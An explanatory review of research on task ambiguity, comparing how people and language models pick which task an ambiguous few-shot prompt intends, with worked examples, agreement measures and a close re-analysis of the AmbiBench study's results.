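# Human and language model agreement on which task an ambiguous prompt intends

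## When a prompt fits more than one task

A prompt has task ambiguity when its instruction and examples fit more than one task. A prompt is the text that a user gives to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of writing to predict what comes next. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave such ambiguous prompts to people and models, using a set of test tasks they named AmbiBench. In one prompt, "The hawk is in the canyon" is labeled X and "The director is in the museum" is labeled Y. The respondent then has to label "The hiker is in the meadow".

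X may mark sentences about animals, since a hawk is an animal and a director is not, or it may equally mark sentences about outdoor places. Both rules give the right labels for the first two sentences, but they give different labels for the sentence about the hiker, who is a human in an outdoor place.

| Sentence | Label in the prompt | Label if X marks animals | Label if X marks outdoor places |
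|---|---|---|---|
| The hawk is in the canyon | X | X | X |
| The director is in the museum | Y | Y | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow | (to be supplied) | Y | X |

In the study's version the hiker's label is X, so location decides. A Y would have pointed to animals.

The two sentences with labels are labelled examples, the input and answer pairs in a prompt (some papers call them demonstrations). The hiker sentence is a disambiguating item, a test input on which the candidate tasks give different answers, so the answer shows which task the respondent adopted. Most new sentences of the same kind as the examples would not show this. "The worm is in the river" gets an X under both rules, and someone could label a hundred such sentences correctly by following either one.

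The designated task is the one the experimenter counts as correct. In the hawk prompt it is location, but AmbiBench picks it at random, so a respondent who answers Y has not reasoned badly. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) make the same point about more natural text in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models sixteen reviews in which every positive review was of a film and every negative one was of a restaurant, and noted that a user could have meant the labels to follow either sentiment or subject. Accuracy therefore does not measure agreement, since a person and a model that both answer Y for the hiker agree completely but both score zero.

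A default reading is the task or meaning a person or model adopts when nothing in the prompt settles the choice. Defaults can be consistent across repeated attempts. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers removed information from short programming exercises and had coding models write ten programs for each. On 50% to 73% of the exercises in one collection, depending on the model and the version of the test, all ten programs behaved alike. For those exercises, comparing the programs would not have revealed that the description was incomplete.

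Ordinary requests often leave part of the task unspecified. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200m dash, which doesn't specify the table's format or contents. Examples can also mislead by coincidence. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues imagined an employee who shows a model two commands for creating cloud storage, both of which happen to be for people with Japanese names and place the storage in Japan. The commands don't show whether storage for Margaret Richards belongs there too, and the GPT-3 model they tried sometimes put such storage in Japan and sometimes elsewhere. Missing details cause problems for later models as well. *GDPval* (2025), a test built from professional work tasks, compared the original prompts with versions cut to 42% of their length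 on average, which left out details such as where in the reference files to find the data. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on the shortened versions, because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Ambiguous inputs, vague words and hard tasks

Some prompts are difficult because the input is ambiguous, even when the task is not. In "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task may be clear, such as saying whom "her" refers to, but the sentence has two meanings. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues distinguish ambiguous inputs from ambiguous tasks in a footnote. The distinction matters because more labelled examples can clarify the task but not this sentence. One more example would settle whether to classify by animals or places, both for the hiker sentence and for every later one. Adding examples of correctly resolved pronouns would not show whose phone the nurse was holding.

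Vagueness in the strict sense is different, because a vague word has one meaning with unclear boundaries. People told to mark long reviews with an X know what the task is but may hesitate over a review of middling length. Si and colleagues had to set a threshold before they could use length as a feature. In everyday speech, however, "vague" often means unspecific, and unspecific wording does create task ambiguity. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for long pieces of work, makes complete prompts incomplete by deleting a detail or replacing it with either loose wording such as "the file" or a generic phrase such as "appropriate format". If the folder holds several files, "the file" could mean any of them, so the prompt fits several tasks. *AM-Bench* (2026) sorts such gaps by whether the goal, the context or a constraint is missing or unclear.

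A model can also understand what the user means and still fail because the task is hard. In *ICLWorld* (2026), agents (models that act through software or a robot) have to follow a user's rule while they work. Before acting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97% to 98% of multiple-choice questions about the rule. Yet across the benchmark's tasks and rules, agents identified the rule but failed to carry it out in 53% to 69% of cases.

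To tell whether a model read an ambiguous prompt differently or lacked the skill for the intended task, an experimenter can remove the ambiguity without changing the task's difficulty. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. The examples [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 fit two rules, picking the first number and picking the even number. Changing the second example to [3, 4] → 4 rules out picking the first number. With that change, the model picked the even number from new lists 94% of the time, compared with 0% for the ambiguous examples. So the model could pick the even number, but had evidently taken the ambiguous examples to mean picking the first. Yang and colleagues did not test people on the lists, so the 0% is not evidence that people and the model disagree,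 since many people might also pick the first number.

### How a model gets a task from text

Users can give a language model a new task without retraining it, which Brown and colleagues called in-context learning. The model receives an instruction, some labelled examples, or both, and continues the text by predicting what comes next. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. For the hawk prompt, the model uses the two labelled sentences and the unlabelled one to compute a probability for every word or symbol that could follow. If X is more probable than Y, the model has in effect applied the outdoor rule, even if it never puts that rule into words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this a form of pattern completion. Researchers have several competing accounts of why it works. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists among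 them Bayesian inference, a way of weighing hypotheses against evidence, and gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network.

Initial evidence from Yang and colleagues suggests that when a prompt fits two tasks, both can be active inside the model at once. Their prompt paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*. They wanted the maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America", because North Korea can be the missile's maker or its country. Yang and colleagues had already found components of the model whose output, translated into words, describes the task at hand. With the ambiguous example in the prompt, the components for "maker" responded more weakly than with a clear example, and those for "country" responded more strongly.

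This research involves two kinds of language model. A base model is trained only to predict text, so its answer to the hawk prompt reflects what tends to follow such patterns in its training text. A feedback-trained model is trained further, on human-written answers or human ratings, to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which has the same architecture. People compared pairs of the model's outputs, and further training rewarded the kind they preferred. Raters have to interpret a request before they can judge an answer to it, so their default readings may well have influenced the training, along with their preferences about style.

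However, comparisons between base and feedback-trained models seldom isolate the effect of feedback training. The early studies use two GPT-3 models, davinci (base) and text-davinci-002 (feedback-trained). According to Si and colleagues, these differ in their original training text as well as in the later instruction training. OpenAI also had not published the size of text-davinci-002.

### Where the idea came from

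Tamkin, Handa and colleagues trace task ambiguity to few-shot learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from a handful of examples. In *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Finn, Xu and Levine (2018) worked on systems that practise on many related tasks to learn new ones quickly. Practice gives such a system a prior, a set of expectations about which tasks are likely. Finn and colleagues pointed out that even the best possible prior may not be enough to identify a new task, because the examples may contain too little information.

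The experiment used photographs of faces. Each practice task was to identify faces with two particular attributes. In the test, the five positive examples shared three attributes, so three tasks fit the labels, one for each pair of attributes. A standard method settled on one of the three every time. The new method generated several classifiers, which covered 1.94 of the three tasks on average, with accuracy of about 88% against 89% for the standard method. The aim was to keep multiple possible tasks under consideration, whereas later studies mostly examine which one a model picks.

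Research on image recognition ran into the same problem when networks failed on new data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases in which a network learned a rule that worked on the available data but failed elsewhere. One system for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan. The paper's own demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons are in the other two corners and are smaller. Shape, size and location therefore each sort the pictures perfectly. People typically sort them by shape, but the network used location, and it did no better than guessing once location no longer predicted the answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder",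 but add that people often have clear expectations about it.

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, then tested whether a model could resolve the ambiguity by requesting labels. A classifier that has seen only red squares and blue circles can't know how to classify a blue square, but a label for one would show whether color or shape matters. In a set of bird photographs where 95% of the birds appeared against their usual background, pretrained models disproportionately requested labels for the exceptions, such as landbirds over water. They needed as little as a fifth of the labels that random selection required. Models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing which examples to label, or did worse. AmbiBench tested both people and models on ambiguous prompts, where an instruction can also help identify the task.

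### Why examples leave several rules open

The sentences about hawks and hikers come from a template with twenty subjects and twenty places, which makes 400 sentences. A rule here is any assignment of X or Y to each sentence. Two labelled examples fix two assignments and leave 398 free, so 2<sup>398</sup> rules fit the prompt. Twenty different examples still leave 2<sup>380</sup>. Only labelling all 400 would leave a single rule, and then there would be no sentences left to predict. Ordinary language has no limit on the number of sentences, so no finite prompt can narrow the rules to one.

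Nearly all of the rules that fit the examples are absurd, such as answering X for the hawk in the canyon and Y for everything else. Nobody considers these rules even though they fit, so something in the learner must exclude them.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows what the examples can and cannot do. Write A for the animal rule, O for the outdoor rule and D for the labels in the prompt:

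$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(O \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid O)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(O)}$$

Both rules predict the first two labels with certainty, so the first fraction on the right equals 1 and the examples leave the odds unchanged. A hundred more examples of animals outdoors and people indoors would not change them either. A hiker labeled X would reduce P(D | A) to zero, which rules out A and leaves only the other of the two rules.

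The examples therefore need to distinguish between the candidate tasks. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares equal numbers of examples that differ only in whether they fit several rules or just one. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters were more accurate when the examples fit just one rule, and the gap generally widened with more examples. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that adding text to a prompt does not increase task ambiguity on average, though the added text may not reduce it either.

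Philosophers have known about this problem since David Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. In the twentieth century, Nelson Goodman made the problem more precise with the word "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. "Grue" fits every emerald examined so far as well as "green" does.

Any learner that generalizes beyond its examples therefore needs preferences among the rules that fit them. Machine learning researchers call these preferences, taken together, an inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues attribute it to a network's architecture, training data, training objective and the procedure that adjusts its weights. A feature bias is the narrower tendency to follow one feature of the inputs when two features predict the labels equally well. With the film and restaurant reviews, GPT-3 strongly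 favoured sentiment over topic. This bias helps users who meant sentiment, but those who meant topic have to add something, such as an instruction, which may not outweigh it.

Comparing people with models is informative because people have their own preferences about which task an ambiguous prompt intends. A person and a model may agree on an ordinary test item merely because both can do the task. The prompt doesn't determine the answer to a disambiguating item, so each respondent has to rely on their own preferences. Anyone who writes a prompt with only two examples is relying on the reader to share theirs.

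One shared answer is weak evidence, since a model that guessed between X and Y would match a given person half the time. Each item also distinguishes only between rules that give different answers to it. If a full-sized star appears in a corner where the moons used to be, the answer can distinguish classifying by shape from classifying by location, but not from classifying by size. A network that only counted white pixels would give the same answer as a person who went by shape.

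## How agreement is measured

Whether an answer to an ambiguous prompt is correct depends on the standard used. The experimenter may judge it against the designated task, the reading most participants choose, or what the writer of the prompt meant. Studies often fail to distinguish these standards, although the correct answer can differ between them.

### Designated task, majority reading and writer's meaning

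A benchmark's official answers can differ from the ones people choose. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on matters such as irony, morality and social situations. Each question had one official answer, and participants agreed with it 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about recognising supportive remarks, they agreed only 45% of the time, slightly below chance. The official label for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", yet participants rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average. A model that answered "unsupportive" would be marked correct while disagreeing with most people.

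The majority reading can also differ from what the writer meant. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) used a block-building game whose instructions sometimes leave out a colour or a number. After building a blue stack, people told to "stack two blocks" beside it assume that the new blocks should be blue too. One fictional speaker, Pragmatic Pia, always means this kind of default. Another, Literal Lisa, means it in only four of her twelve incomplete instructions, so a builder who always followed the default would get the other eight wrong. In a study of ordinary writing, *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) similarly found that readers' labels for the emotion in a text differed significantly from the author's own.

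Researchers can record a prompt's intended class separately from the labels other people give it. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) used 30 prompts, each written to fit one of three classes, and had people other than the writers classify them. The study kept both the full spread of their labels and the most common label, and compared the models with these people rather than with the intended classes.

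A program assembled AmbiBench's prompts, so no writer's intention lies behind them. The only possible standards for measuring agreement are the designated task and the participants' own choices.

### Why a firm default can average 50%

AmbiBench picks the designated task at random, so a group that agrees completely on what a prompt means can get the same average score as a group that guesses. Suppose everyone in a group reads the hawk prompt as being about location. They score 100% when location is the designated task and 0% when animals are. If each task is designated equally often, the group averages 50%, which is also the expected score from random guessing.

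If a share *p* of the group goes by location, the group scores *p* on one half of the prompts and 1 − *p* on the other half, so its average is 50% whatever the value of *p*. An overall score of 50% is therefore no evidence that people lack a default.

Scoring each feature separately would show whether people default to one of them. When Tamkin and colleagues withheld the part of the instruction that named the feature, people scored around 50% overall but 100% when the designated feature was negation (whether the sentence contained a word such as "not"). The researchers suggest that negation may be especially noticeable to people. If people did default to negation, they should score close to 0% on the same kind of sentence when the designated feature is the rival one, a proper noun. The 100% comes from a handful of answers, since 84 people covered six features under two kinds of instruction.

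### Accuracy on a feature

Si and colleagues score the same answers against each rule in turn, so neither has to count as correct. Write *f*(*x*) for the respondent's answer to item *x*, and *h*(*x*) for the label that *x* gets if feature *h* decides. Accuracy on *h* is the share of disambiguating items on which the two are equal:

$$\text{accuracy on } h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

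Here *D* is the set of disambiguating items and |*D*| is their number. The bracketed term equals 1 when the answer matches the rule and 0 when it doesn't.

When there are two competing features and two labels, any valid answer to a disambiguating item matches the rule for exactly one feature, so the two accuracies sum to 1. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on the location rule has 20% accuracy on the animal rule.

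The test set also has to be balanced. "The hiker is in the meadow" gets an X only under the location rule, and "The hawk is in the museum" gets an X only under the animal rule. A respondent who answered X to everything would score 100% on location if all the items resembled the first sentence. With equal numbers of both kinds, that respondent would score 50% on each feature. Si and colleagues used 1,200 test items balanced this way and averaged the results over three sets of sixteen labelled examples.

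A respondent may score 50% by guessing, by repeating one label, or by classifying some items by location and others by animal. The individual answers can often show which of these happened.

Si and colleagues took the label with the higher probability as the model's answer. A model that gave the location label a probability of 51% on every item would therefore reach 100% accuracy on location. Accuracy shows how consistently a model favours a feature, but even a high score gives little information about how strongly the model favours it on any one item.

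These measures describe one respondent at a time, so they do not yet measure agreement. Comparing people with a model requires scoring both, preferably item by item, because a person who goes by location only for hikers and a model that does so only for hawks could both score 50% without ever giving the same answer.

### Matching one person or matching the whole group

The simplest measure of agreement is how often the model gives the same answer as a randomly chosen person. Another approach is to compare the model's whole spread of answers with people's. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does this. Let *P* be the shares of people who choose each reading, *Q* the model's shares, and *M* the average of the two. Then

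$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

where *i* runs over the readings, and a reading with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is 0 when the two spreads are identical and 1 when they have no reading in common.

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses that measure on its own to compare people's labels with a model's predictions. It becomes infinite when applied directly to *P* and *Q* if the model never gives a reading that at least one person chose. Comparing each side with the average avoids this because the average includes every reading that either side gave.

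Suppose people split 90 to 10 between two readings of a prompt. The table compares three imaginary models. Its last column shows the score each would get if the experimenter had designated the minority reading as correct.

| Model | Matches a randomly chosen person | Divergence from people | Score if the minority reading is designated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the majority reading | 90% | 0.05 bits | 0% |
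| Copies the 90 to 10 split | 82% | 0 bits | 10% |
| Guesses | 50% | 0.15 bits | 50% |

The 82% is the chance that both choose the majority reading (0.9 × 0.9) plus the chance that both choose the other (0.1 × 0.1). For the model that always chooses the majority reading, the average distribution *M* gives that reading 95% and the other 5%. The divergence from *M* is 0.030 bits for people's distribution and 0.074 bits for the model's, and the mean of the two is 0.052 bits.

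The first two models change places depending on the measure, and the guessing model ranks first in the last column. Two randomly chosen people also match each other 82% of the time, so the model that always takes the majority reading agrees with people more often than they agree among themselves. That suits someone who wants to be understood but not a researcher who wants a model to stand in for a population.

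In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report two measures for 50 models on 258 psychology experiments. One is *R*², the squared correlation between people's average answers and the model's. It runs from 0 to 1, but a model can score 1 without matching how people split. If people split 60 to 40 on one prompt and 70 to 30 on another, a model that split 70 to 30 and 90 to 10 would get a perfect *R*² even though its splits were twice as lopsided. The other measure is the divergence between the distribution of people's answers and the model's, calculated as Jensen-Shannon divergence for multiple-choice questions. On text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest *R*², at 0.59, compared with 0.48 for Kimi K2.5. Their divergences were nearly equal, at 0.11 and 0.10.

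A divergence also needs a human baseline, because two groups of people never answer identically. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) gives Jensen-Shannon values for a difficult labelling task with many categories. People's labels diverged from other people's by 0.35, which makes GPT-5's divergence of 0.47 from people look less poor than it would alone.

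### What a fair comparison needs

A difference between people and a model may come from how they were tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the system under test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how comparisons become uneven when people get instructions and practice trials while models get only the question.

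Tamkin and colleagues showed people the same prompt text that the models received. They used two layouts, one with arrows before the labels and one with "Q" and "A", because layout alone can change a model's answers. One model, T0++, typically answered with nouns instead of letters in the arrow layout. Only the human participants also received a short introduction, which asked them to continue the pattern and warned that it might not be obvious at first. The researchers added it because people in pilot runs had quit in confusion or frustration.

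People and models sometimes also work in different media. In the block-building game, people placed coloured blocks in a 3D space, while models wrote out coordinates. In some grid puzzles, people see colours where a model reads number codes. Wu and colleagues reduce these mismatches by generating the web page for people and the prompt for models from a single specification.

A model normally has no memory of earlier prompts, but a person who has just found that one prompt's task depended on location may look for location in the next. Tamkin and colleagues therefore recruited a new participant for every prompt. The drawback is that nobody can tell whether the same person would choose location twice.

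The answer format also affects measured agreement. AmbiBench participants typed X or Y into a box instead of choosing from a list, to mirror what models do. With free answers, some base models often produced something else, such as Z, and so scored below 50%. The two accuracies then no longer sum to 100%. For example, a model that answers Z a fifth of the time and otherwise always follows location scores 80% on location and 0% on animals. Forcing a choice between X and Y, as Si and colleagues did, would show that the model always prefers location but hide its trouble with the format. Reporting invalid answers separately shows both the preference and the formatting problem.

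Experimenters can also read a model's probabilities directly, if its developer makes them available. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) argues for using open models in research so that these probabilities are available.

Without access to a model's probabilities, the experimenter has to ask the same question many times, since one answer can't show a split. The temperature setting, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, has to be above zero, or the model will give practically the same answer each time. Even then, models vary less than people. In tests by Wu and colleagues, repeated answers from GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus.

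For their main results on divergence, Wu and colleagues instead asked each model to predict how people's answers would be distributed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's median divergence on text experiments was 0.11 with this method and 0.29 when they used ten of the model's actual answers, so it was evidently better at predicting people's disagreements than at reproducing them. A model's actual answers are better evidence of which task it takes a prompt to intend, because they are what a user would get.

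The number of people per item limits what a study can find. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, averaged ten model answers per item and compared them with existing data from at least nine people. If 90% of a population favors one reading, nine people drawn from it at random will all choose that reading 39% of the time, and the data will show no split. Small groups are enough only when the difference is large. In one experiment used by Wu and colleagues, 2 of 11 people thought that 41 belonged with 15, 39 and 35, while three leading models answered yes in every run. The true share of people who would answer yes could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%, but even 52% is far below the models' 100%.

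The choice of human participants also matters. Tamkin and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and caution that this group is only one sample of humanity.

### When people disagree with each other

A benchmark with one correct answer per item treats disagreement among people as error. Ying and colleagues argue that researchers should keep the full distribution of answers, because a majority vote discards information about how people think. They also separate disagreement over an unclear input, such as a blurred picture, from disagreement over what the question asks. Studies of task ambiguity measure the second kind of disagreement.

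A 50-50 split may mean that half the participants are sure of one reading and half are sure of the other, or that everyone is unsure. Ying and colleagues asked participants for a rating on a sliding scale and, separately, for their confidence in it. On some questions about irony and imaginary worlds, the ratings clustered at both ends of the scale and participants were confident in them, so they disagreed rather than being unsure.

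When people disagree about what a prompt means, a model that always reports one reading hides that disagreement from its users. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate meanings without the discussion that people would normally have. One of its examples is a US judge, Kevin Newsom, who asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. The model answered with an unqualified yes, but gave the opposite answer to other prompts. Someone who saw only one answer wouldn't learn that the case depended on the meaning of "landscaping". *What Did They Mean?* (2026) raises a similar concern about people who ask models to explain someone else's behaviour, where there may be no settled truth.

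People and institutions also routinely settle ambiguous terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models do so at far greater scale, that users tend to take the output as final, and that there is usually no procedure for appeal. They add that agreement among models could make matters worse by suggesting a consensus that doesn't exist among people. Their paper is a conceptual argument illustrated with cases, and it doesn't measure how often these harms occur. The low variability that Wu and colleagues found supports its premise that models tend to give one reading where people give several.

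Many tasks require one answer. The sentence about the hiker needs an X or a Y, and a program has to put its files somewhere. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that models must often choose one reading to be useful. How many people that choice fails depends on how they split. Always choosing the majority reading fails one person in ten when people split 90 to 10, but nearly half of them when they split 55 to 45.

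A model can also give its best guess and mention the alternatives. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest interfaces that show several readings side by side. They describe an online content moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case and passes the case to a person when the paraphrases lead to different decisions.

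## People and models on the six AmbiBench tasks

The AmbiBench study dates from 2022, and Tamkin and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023. Developers have since replaced every model it tested, so its model results are now only of historical interest. Its human results still matter because few other experiments have given people and models the same ambiguous prompts with the two candidate tasks known in advance.

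### Six features in three pairs

AmbiBench has three sentence templates. Each varies two features at once, and either feature can determine whether a sentence is labeled X or Y.

| Template | One feature | The other feature | Possible sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *subject* is in the *place* | Human or animal | Indoor or outdoor place | 400 |
| *He or she* is in the *indoor place* with the *leader* | Religious or secular leader | Male or female pronoun | 400 |
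| *Noun* *verb phrase* in the *indoor place* | Proper or common noun | Negated or affirmative verb | 2,000 |

The hawk and the hiker come from the first template. The second produces sentences such as "He is in the museum with the rabbi", and the third produces "Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio", which has both a proper noun and a negation. The word lists are short, with ten professions, ten animals, ten religious leaders and so on. The place also varies in the second and third templates, but it is always indoors and never affects the label.

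Tamkin and colleagues wanted the simplest possible test in which they could control the amount of ambiguity. They left out features such as full stops and capital letters, which people may notice much more easily than models do, because models receive text in chunks that can hide single characters. Even so, the templates created a few unintended rules. Every sentence with a common noun begins with "The" and no sentence with a proper noun does, so someone who sorted by the first word would get a perfect score on proper nouns without noticing the names. Neither of the two main experiments could distinguish this strategy from the intended one.

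Each prompt opened with an instruction. The informative version named the feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains a proper noun and 'Y' otherwise". The uninformative version replaced the feature with the bracketed words "category withheld". The program randomly chose the designated task, which letter went with which value, and the order of the sentences. To check whether the bracketed phrase confused the models, the researchers replaced it with the nonsense word "wug" for davinci and text-davinci-002, and accuracy stayed the same. They do not report a similar check on people.

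The models came from three developers. Those from OpenAI were four base models (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, in order of size) and feedback-trained versions of each, including two of davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. AI21 Studio's Jurassic-1 Jumbo is a base model with 178 billion parameters, slightly more than davinci's 175 billion. T0++, with 11 billion parameters, was further trained on a large collection of written task instructions. Tamkin and colleagues added Flan-T5, which has the same size and kind of training as T0++, for the conference version. They tested each model on 720 prompts for each kind of instruction, or about 120 per feature.

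To score OpenAI's models and Jurassic-1 Jumbo, the researchers gave them the whole prompt with the correct labels filled in and recorded the probability of each label. Filling in a label does not reveal the answer, because these models process text in one direction and the label's probability depends only on what comes before it. Each person saw one prompt in the first experiment or one series of twenty sentences in the second.

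### Two examples, with and without the feature's name

In the first experiment, each prompt had two labelled examples and a third sentence to label. The two features, subject and location, varied together in the examples. In one prompt, the horse in the woodlands is labelled Y and the student in the laboratory is labelled X, so the X could mean either a human or an indoor place. The third sentence, "The mountain lion is in the film studio", puts an animal indoors, so its label is X if location matters and Y if the subject does. The instruction in this prompt named humans, so Y was correct.

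When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six features. The two feedback-trained versions of davinci did almost as well. All the other models did relatively poorly, including the smaller feedback-trained models and even the large base models davinci and Jurassic-1 Jumbo.

The human group was small. If 33 people took this version, as seems most likely, each feature had five or six participants, and the five perfect scores come from about 28 answers in total. People's true accuracy on those features is therefore probably above 87%, but the sample is too small to distinguish their accuracy from that of a model that scores in the nineties.

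High accuracy in this condition means that people and the best models agreed. If people are always right and a model is right 90% of the time, they give the same answer on 90% of the prompts. But the instruction produced this agreement, so the result shows that text-davinci-003 could use an instruction to choose between two rules, but not which rule it would have used without one.

With the feature withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%, which Tamkin and colleagues attribute to random choice between X and Y. Their data can't establish that for people. Suppose eight participants had prompts with location as the designated task and four answered correctly. The true share of people who go by location could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%, so even a four-to-one preference for either places or animals could easily have gone unnoticed.

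### How firm is the negation default?

The exception was negation, on which people scored 100%. The researchers suggest that people have a bias towards negation that models lack. If so, people and the models of 2022 differed in this default reading.

Chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation. About 51 people appear to have taken the version with the feature withheld, which is eight or nine per feature. If eight people guess, the probability that all of them are right is 1 in 256. But a perfect score on any of AmbiBench's six features would have attracted attention, and the probability that at least one of six such groups gets everything right is about 2%.

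It is also unclear how many people took each version. The appendix lists 51 participants for the "unambiguous instruction" test and 33 for the "informative instruction" test, but both names describe the same condition. "Unambiguous" is presumably a mistake for "uninformative", and the conference version repeats it. If the two numbers are swapped, only five or six people answered the negation prompts without being told the feature. The probability of at least one perfect score then rises to 9% with six people guessing per feature, or 17% with five.

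The score on proper nouns matters more than any of these figures, because a true default to negation would push it close to 0%. The choice of designated task affects only the marking, so people marked on negation and people marked on proper nouns saw the same kind of prompt, such as this one from the study:

| Sentence | Label | If negation decides | If proper nouns decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student was not in the hotel lobby | X | X | X |
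| Lebron James is in the theatre | Y | Y | Y |
| Christopher Nolan could not be in the house | (to be supplied) | X | Y |

If the people scored on proper nouns did get 0%, then all of the roughly sixteen people who saw those prompts based their answers on negation instead. If they had all been guessing, this would happen about once in 65,000 tries.

Tamkin and colleagues do not discuss proper nouns separately. They mention only negation as an exception to the scores of about 50%, which, taken literally, would put proper nouns near 50% too. In that case, four of the eight people in the proper noun group went by negation, as did all eight in the negation group, for a total of twelve out of sixteen. If people chose at random, twelve or more would go by negation about 4% of the time, so the result would suggest a leaning towards negation that many people don't share.

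The overall average isn't precise enough to show which of these happened. With scores of 50% on the other four features, people would average 50% overall if they scored 0% on proper nouns, and 58% if they scored 50% on them. An average based on 51 answers has a standard error of about seven points, so "approximately 50%" is consistent with both.

Even if all eight people chose negation, the share in the wider population could be as low as 63%. The finding is best read as evidence that most people lean towards negation over proper nouns. It doesn't show whether they would prefer negation to a feature such as location, because AmbiBench never pairs those two.

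It is unclear why negation stands out. All five of the negated verb phrases contain the word "not", so a participant could notice that one example has the word and the other doesn't. However, "he" and "she" are just as easy to spot, and the researchers report no similar result for pronouns. Another possible explanation is the wording of the instruction, since "Output 'X' if the sentence contains a…" could lead respondents to look for something present in the X sentence. If that sentence is the one about the student who was not in the hotel lobby, a negation is an obvious thing to find. But the letters were random, so in about half the prompts the X sentence would have been the one about Lebron James, where a proper noun completes the instruction far more naturally. People marked on negation got those prompts right too, so the wording alone can't explain their score.

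### Twenty examples with feedback

The second experiment always withheld the feature, so people had to work it out from examples. They labelled twenty sentences from one template, one at a time, and saw the correct label after each answer. The designated task stayed the same throughout. The experiment had 96 participants, 16 for each feature, and each model completed 720 such series.

This time the program chose the two features of each sentence independently, so the examples soon began to show which rule applied. In one series, a sentence about a photographer in a restaurant is labelled Y and one about a mountain lion in a river is labelled X, which fits both the subject rule and the location rule. The third sentence, about a hiker in a cave, is labelled X, which fits only the location rule.

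Tamkin and colleagues compared everyone with an ideal learner, which they call a Bayesian oracle. It guesses until the examples settle the task and is always right afterwards. They define it in words, but the design is simple enough to calculate how it should perform. After one example, two rules remain, one for each feature. Each later sentence has an even chance of separating them. After *n* examples, where *n* is at least 1, the task is therefore still open with probability (1/2)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The ideal learner gets half of its guesses right, so its expected accuracy on the next sentence is

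$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1} = 1 - 2^{-n}$$

The ideal learner defined this way does not achieve the highest possible accuracy. While the task is still ambiguous, both rules often give the next sentence the same label, so a learner that knew the two candidates could answer without choosing between them. For example, if "The hawk is in the canyon" is labeled X, "The duck is in the river" must also be labeled X. Such a learner would have to guess only on disambiguating items, and its expected accuracy would be 1 − 2<sup>−(*n*+1)</sup>.

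| Labelled examples seen | Chance that the task is still open | Ideal learner as defined | Learner that guesses only when the rules differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Some series take more sentences than others to show which rule is intended. In one of the study's negation series, the first four sentences alternate between a common noun with a negation and a proper noun without one. The fifth, "Christopher Nolan was not in the museum", is the first to separate the rule about negation from the rule about nouns. A delay that long happens in one series in eight.

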